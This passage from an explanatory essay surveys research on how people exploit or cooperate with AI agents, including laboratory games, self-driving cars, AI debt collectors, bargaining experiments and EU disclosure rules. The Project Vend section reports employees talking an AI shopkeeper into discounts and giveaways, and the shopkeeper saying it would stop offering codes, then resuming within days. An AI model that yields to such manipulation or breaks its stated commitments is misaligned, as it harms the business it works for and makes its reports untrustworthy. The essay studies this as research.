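Work is another setting in which one person's effort can benefit a partner. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, found that people working with robots performed worse than people working with other people, especially when the team shared its pay. They attribute this to a lack of altruism towards robots and a lack of social pressure from them. If a robot can't use the money it loses when a worker slacks off, and can't disapprove, the worker has little reason to work hard beyond their own share of the pay.

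When experimenters don't say who receives the machine's earnings, people seem to believe what suits them. Von Schenk and colleagues asked participants in the no-information group where they thought the machine's money went, and 42% said that nobody got it. Of 150 other people who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, 18% thought so. These readers were also more likely to think that the experimenters kept it (21% against 4%).

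The players gave their answers after choosing, so they may have been making excuses instead of acting on a convenient belief. Either would fit the finding from the 20-country experiment, reported by AlphaGalileo, that people often avoid guilt by deliberately ignoring how their decisions affect others. The comparison between Japan and the United States is also harder to interpret because nobody told participants in either country who would benefit from the AI's points. If fewer people in Japan assumed that nobody would, that alone could have made them both more generous and more prone to guilt.

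### Whether exploiting a machine wrongs anyone

One reply is that people who exploit a machine have done nothing wrong. Karpus said in LMU Munich's press release that "cutting off a robot in traffic doesn't hurt its feelings". In his team's games, the AI's points went to nobody. A second player who shared got 70 points, as did the AI, while one who defected got 100. The researchers paid the defector 30 points more, but they had offered the money on those terms.

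The reply seems right in that game, because sharing with the AI cost the player money and helped no one. Calling it the moral choice confuses appearing generous with being generous. Some of the language in this research has a similar problem. Von Schenk and colleagues classify 55% of their participants as "spiteful" when nobody received the machine's earnings, even though spite requires someone to be harmed.

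The reply fails when someone else bears the machine's loss. If an agent plays for a person under the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used, a player who exploits the agent gains 7 points and the person loses 30, as much as if they had played the game themselves. Similarly, the delivery robot in traffic has no feelings, but holding it up may delay someone's delivery.

It also requires that the machine has nothing to lose, which most people seem to believe. In a survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, 299 people rated how much machines need or desire money at 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. Someone who suspects that some AI systems have interests could reject this condition, but would still need to explain why those interests include points in a game.

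Whether a player can defend exploiting the machine also depends on what they have reason to believe. Knowing that the points go to nobody is a good defense. The defense is much weaker if the player hasn't been told this and believes it because it lets them keep the money, even if it turns out to be true. Most experimenters don't say where the money goes, so much of the exploitation they have recorded has only this weaker defense.

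A different objection is that mistreating machines might lead people to treat each other worse. Bazazi and colleagues accept that discriminating against an AI with a gender may not be a major ethical problem in itself, but warn that it could foster harmful habits and deepen discrimination between people. Karpus and colleagues raise a similar concern. Neither group tested whether this happens. If they are right, that would be a reason not to get used to exploiting machines, but the harm would fall on the people the player met later, not on the machine.

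## From laboratory games to deployed agents

Companies now use AI to sell goods, collect debts, negotiate prices and drive cars. People can take advantage of the AI in all of these jobs, and the laboratory games might predict how often they will. But experimenters fix many conditions that can vary in real encounters.

| Feature | In the games | With a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The experimenter fixes them and tells both players | The two sides may negotiate them, and often don't know what the other stands to gain |
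| Further rounds | Players know the number of rounds, or the chance of another | The person usually decides whether to come back |
| Memory | The partner remembers the whole supergame | The agent may forget everything when a session ends, unless the company keeps records |
| Label | The experimenter states it, truthfully or not | The company discloses it, or people guess from the voice or style |
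| Stakes | Usually a few dollars | Anything from a bag of chips to a loan or a collision |
| Exit | Both players stay to the end | The person can often leave, but the agent usually can't |

### When the agent cannot retaliate

With the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used, a selfish player should cooperate only if d times r is at least 0.35, where d is the chance of another round and r is believed reciprocity. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent and a customer has an 80% chance of coming back. The agent can punish returning customers only if it recognizes them, so r is the chance that it recognizes them multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. If it would retaliate half the time, it has to recognize at least 87.5% of returning customers to give a selfish customer reason to cooperate. An agent that keeps no memory between conversations recognizes none of them, so its r is zero from one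 visit to the next, even if it punishes defections severely within a conversation.

The customer can also choose which round is the last. Someone who talks an agent into selling below cost and never returns has in effect played a one-shot game, so they have no retaliation to fear.

A person who expects no retaliation from a deployed agent may therefore be right, though the same belief was often wrong in the laboratory. For example, GPT-5.2 punished nearly every defection by players who couldn't chat with it.

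Developers also train language models to be helpful, which can make them soft bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models with 216 people in the same bargaining game and found that the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to concede too much compared with human negotiators.

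Customers quickly found this softness in *Project Vend*. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees messaged the AI and talked it into giving out numerous discount codes. It let many other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

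One employee questioned offering a 25% employee discount when nearly all the customers were employees. The AI shopkeeper said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. Anyone who watched this had good reason to think that a refusal wouldn't last. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests, and adds that learning and memory were also substantial problems.

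The company then tried newer models and better tools, including customer-tracking software, and gave the shopkeeper an AI manager. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its December report on this second phase, states that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain some of the fall in discounts. Anthropic gives more credit to making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

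Project Vend shows that people will exploit a compliant, openly artificial agent outside the laboratory. Nobody ran the same shop with a human in charge, so the project did not test whether people exploit such an agent more than they would a person. A human who gave in as easily might have lost just as many tungsten cubes. The customers were also unusual. They worked for Anthropic, which made the model, and the company says they immediately tried to get it to misbehave, many of them presumably in part for fun.

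### Taking the right of way from a self-driving car

Drivers can often see that a car is automated, and many know how such cars behave. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes automated cars as keeping long distances, slowing smoothly and never using the throttle or horn to contest a gap. Cutting in front of one resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a collision is the worst outcome for both sides. A driver who is sure the other car will yield does best by going first.

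InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a video in which a driver explains that she goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she expects them to wait. That expectation is probably correct, and it would be enough to explain her behavior even if she thinks no less of machines than of people.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022) reports a Dutch field test in which 18 people drove on a controlled course with other cars. They accepted smaller gaps in traffic when they could recognize a car as automated, and merged closer in front of it after overtaking. A person secretly controlled the supposedly automated car, so the researchers could compare reactions to its appearance with reactions to an ordinary car.

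The paper calls this "potential exploitation", which seems about right for a sample of 18 drivers. Drivers may also merge closer because they trust an automated car to brake quickly, and those drivers might not think they are taking advantage of it. Researchers disagree on this. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews studies in which drivers seemed to exploit automated cars by merging abruptly, and a reply that such reactions depend on how much drivers trust the technology. It also warns that the automated cars themselves collected much of the data, which may bias it.

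Experience probably matters too. A simulator study in 2017 found that most drivers treated automated cars like any others. The researchers' explanation, reported in Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles* (2017), was that drivers did not yet know enough about these cars to take advantage of them. If the label alone made people less considerate, drivers should not have needed to learn how the cars behave before taking advantage of them.

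Waymo has since changed how its cars behave. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a pedestrian who was crossing in front of one when it started to accelerate as soon as he was past it. He guessed that Waymo had made the programming more aggressive, and the newspaper confirmed it. A software update can make a whole fleet more assertive, and drivers who learned their habits from the old version will misjudge the new one. People should now cut in less if they do it because the cars yield, but about as often if they do it because nobody is at the wheel.

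Current evidence suggests that people exploit reliably yielding machines on the road, as they do in the laboratory. Only small, disputed studies support the claim that people exploit machines more than they exploit each other.

### When the car weakens the threat

Driving aids can also change how people treat one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Each pair drove towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds, and drivers earned more the sooner they arrived. The cars would crash unless one driver swerved off the road, which slowed that driver down.

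Let b be the most a driver can earn in a round, and c the cost of swerving. Drivers who take turns earn b − c/2 a round on average. A driver who refuses to take turns risks a crash, because the other driver can refuse too. In some groups, the researchers removed this risk with autosteering, which swerved both cars at the last moment at a cost no greater than c. Going straight then earned a driver at least as much as swerving, whatever the other driver did.

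Other groups had autobraking, which stopped the cars once but left the drivers to decide who should give way. Half the pairs in each group could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows how often drivers took turns.

| Driving aid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

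Turn-taking disappeared with autosteering, even though drivers could still talk. In a supplementary experiment, this effect persisted after the researchers switched the system off. With autosteering, two drivers who both swerved earned no more than two who both went straight, so the game was not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, although Shirado and colleagues describe autosteering as turning Chicken into one. Drivers could still gain by taking turns, provided that the automatic swerve cost more than half as much as the manual one. But a driver who refused to take turns now risked only an automatic swerve instead of a head-on crash, so a partner's retaliation hurt less.

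The experiment shows that people can stop reciprocating with each other when a machine makes retaliation milder. Both drivers were human, so it is not evidence about how people treat machines. The effect could matter wherever an assistant reduces the harm that each side of a dispute can do to the other, though nobody seems to have tested this with language models.

### Broken promises to an AI debt collector

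The best field evidence comes from a large Chinese online lender. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied its calls to borrowers who were late with payments. The AI callers followed scripts, sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories, and spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognize as synthetic.

Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of its larger overdue debts for testing. Humans called half of the borrowers throughout. AI called the other half on days two to five after the due date, and humans called them after that. Choi and colleagues analyzed borrowers who were late for the second time. The table shows how much less the lender recovered when AI called first, as a share of the late payment.

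| Days after the due date | Shortfall with AI first, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

Debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less stayed with AI callers almost permanently, so Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below that limit with debts just above it. After a month, the lender had recovered 9 percentage points less of the smaller debts, and after a year, about 5 points less.

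Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. In the first call that each borrower answered, AI callers were 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise. Borrowers also kept promises made to an AI less often. Those who had promised a human were 20 points more likely to pay by the end of the day, even though they had until the end of the next day.

People who make promises may be more willing to pay anyway, so Choi and colleagues compared borrowers who promised with those who didn't. Borrowers who promised were 25 percentage points more likely to pay on the same day if the caller was human, and 13 points more likely if it was an AI. Some of the gap between human and AI callers comes from the AI's mistakes in recording promises. When an assistant checked 200 transcripts, 16 of the 100 calls that the AI had recorded as promises contained none, and 5 of the other 100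 did contain one. If borrowers in the misrecorded calls paid at the same rates as others who had or hadn't promised, correcting these mistakes would raise the 13 points to about 16, still well short of 25.

This agrees with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which students broke promises to the cooperative agents more often than promises to humans. In the debt study, the lender got the money whoever called, so the gap can't come from a belief that a machine has no use for it. The main penalties for defaulting did not depend on the caller either. The lender reported borrowers to credit agencies after 90 days and refused them further loans, and the AI warned them of such consequences. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obligation towards the AI, which would explain the broken promises.

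But the AI callers were also worse at the job. Their calls lasted 28 seconds on average, 19 seconds less than human calls, and they called less often. When they followed up on a promise the same day, they took about 214 minutes, compared with about 95 for a typical human caller. Borrowers might therefore have felt less pressure. Choi and colleagues estimate that, even on generous assumptions, the timing of calls explains about 3 points of the 9-point gap on day two, which leaves 6 points for everything else, including clumsy conversation. To isolate the effect of the label, the lender would have had to use the same voice and script for all borrowers and tell only some of them that the caller was an AI.

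Early contact with AI also did lasting harm to repayment. Borrowers whom an AI had called first were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. They might have concluded that the lender wasn't serious about collecting, but Choi and colleagues doubt that this belief would survive almost a year of calls from humans. Calls at weekends or from inexperienced staff also brought in less money at first, but that loss disappeared within days. But those callers were still much more effective than the AI, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

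The stakes here were far higher than in most games. The average late payment in the lender's records was 1,128 yuan, or about $160, and AI callers generally did worse at first when more money was overdue. So people's readiness to break promises to a machine extends to real debts and is not caused by the small stakes in laboratory games. No one has tested whether it holds for an AI caller that can converse as well as a person. No published field experiment seems to have compared how people treat a disclosed LLM agent and a human doing the same job in service, sales or negotiation.

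### When people can choose another partner

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let players choose a partner, whereas most experiments assign one. In each round a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If the selector gave them away, the researchers tripled them, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates one question. Half of the candidates were people and half were bots running GPT-4o. Pairings changed every round, so no candidate could build a personal reputation.

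In one version, icons showed which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, selectors chose a human 53% of the time and a bot 36%. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose a human 39% of the time and a bot 54%. Selectors had good reason to change, because the bots returned far more points. In the first of the three studies, bots returned 19 points on average, compared with 11 for humans in the same groups.

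In those first two rounds, selectors preferred humans even though they expected about 14 points back from a bot and 12 from a human, so distrust doesn't explain their early reluctance to choose bots. They seem to have been willing to accept a slightly lower return to deal with a person, at least until they had seen how many points they were losing.

Without icons, selectors gave people some of the credit for the bots' generosity and blamed bots for people's meanness. In an 18-round version, selectors increasingly kept their points when there were no icons and moved to the bots when there were. Disclosure therefore made selectors choose the bots less often at first, but the bots recovered later. This is more encouraging than the 50-round experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, where the effect of the label did not fade. The bots' generosity was much easier to learn than the habits of an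 algorithm that sometimes punishes and sometimes forgives.

Reluctance to deal with a machine may thus fade in a market where people can compare results and switch. The experiment does not show that exploitation fades too, because selectors had no way to cheat a candidate. They could only trust one or decline to, like the first player in a Trust game. Someone looking for an agent to exploit would also learn to prefer the most generous. Nobody has yet tested what happens when the AI can leave too, as a human shopkeeper can by banning a customer.

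### When the payoffs are open to negotiation

Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate terms with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with customers. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites both as reasons to study bargaining with AI. In the experiment, 78 participants in Osaka bargained over 100 points for ten rounds, with a new pairing each round. One group played other people, while two groups knowingly played GPT-5.4.

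The first player proposed a split. The second could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first could then accept that or make a final offer. At each new stage, the first player's points shrank to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

A selfish first player should open by offering 16 points. In the last stage they could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to them by then, so they would accept 60 points in the second stage, which are also worth 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16 by then, so the second player should accept 16 at the start. Hardly anyone offered so little. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the AI. Participants offered an even split in 27 of 130 offers to humans and 9 of 130 to the AI. Each set of 130 offers came from only 26 people, so the reported p-value (below 0.001) may overstate how certain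 the difference is.

In bargaining, players can retaliate by refusing an offer. GPT-5.4 accepted 83% of opening offers below 50 points, and people accepted 85% of such offers from other people. Anyone who offered the AI less because they thought it would accept anything was mistaken, though it received slightly lower offers than people did. Participants with AI partners were somewhat more likely to report probing for the lowest offer their partner would take, but the difference was only marginally significant.

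In the third group, the AI's points could go towards another participant's payment. This left opening offers to the AI unchanged, at 38.3 points, but participants accepted 98% of its low offers, compared with 86% when the points went to nobody. They refused fewer even though their own points counted only half the time under this payment rule, so refusing a bad offer cost them less. Apparently people were reluctant to destroy money that another person might receive, but not ready to give that person more. The experimenters never said outright that someone else might gain, so participants had to work this out from the rules.

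*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of the label in a larger experiment with 2,234 participants. Three players divided 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but each saw the others labeled as human or AI. Groups stayed together for ten rounds.

| In groups with both labels | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
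|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labeled as AI earned about 18% less. Exclusion accounted for 29% of the gap, and worse terms accounted for the rest. These players earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds, unlike the bias against bots in the partner-choice game. In that game, the bots were better partners than people and selectors could learn this, whereas here the players labeled as AI were ordinary people with no special generosity to discover.

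Describing the AI as acting for a human barely changed the gap, which was £0.15 per round, compared with £0.16 when the AI was described as independent. This result and the opening offers in Osaka cast doubt on the idea that naming a human beneficiary will protect a deployed agent. However, von Schenk and colleagues found that naming one made a large difference when people simply divided money. Bargainers may think less about who benefits because they are thinking about what the other side will accept.

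The machine penalty clearly transfers to bargaining in the laboratory, but the evidence for exploitation is weaker. Godazgar and colleagues predicted that players would keep more for themselves in two-player deals with a supposed AI than with a supposed human. They kept about 0.18 points more, with a 95% interval from 0.03 points less to 0.39 more. The experiment also can't separate players' lower regard for the AI from a belief that it would settle for less.

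### A label that companies may not hide

Several experimenters got more cooperation by concealing that the partner was a machine. Companies that serve people in the European Union can no longer rely on concealment, because the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). These duties include telling people, in certain circumstances, that they are interacting with an AI.

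According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the EU had shortly before amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment left the transparency duties in place, with one narrow exception for labeling the output of older generative systems. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that this exception allowed four extra months, until 2 December 2026. It did not affect whether a chatbot must disclose what it is.

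The duty to disclose covers systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots and avatars. According to Houthoff's *AI Act*, it applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, and is meant to prevent deception and let people make informed decisions. It therefore covers an ordinary customer service bot, but probably not a person who privately asks a chatbot how to bargain and then does the talking, since the AI never deals with the other side. So the secret delegation that Dvorak and colleagues studied could remain common.

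Most lawful products in the EU therefore cannot rely on cooperation that depends on a false "human" label, however well it works in the laboratory. But disclosure can greatly reduce sales. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but lost 80% of those sales when they first disclosed that they were AI. The offer was attractive to the borrowers, so most of the lost sales were probably due to reluctance to deal with a machine rather than attempts to exploit one.

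An agent that discloses it is an AI can still explain how it will respond to a broken agreement and who will bear the loss. It can also keep records to recognize anyone who cheated it last time. The laboratory results give some reason to think that a credible warning would help, but less reason to think that it would help to say who bears the loss. A company could test the warning by having the agent disclose that it is an AI in every conversation but give the warning in only some, then comparing how many customers kept their word.
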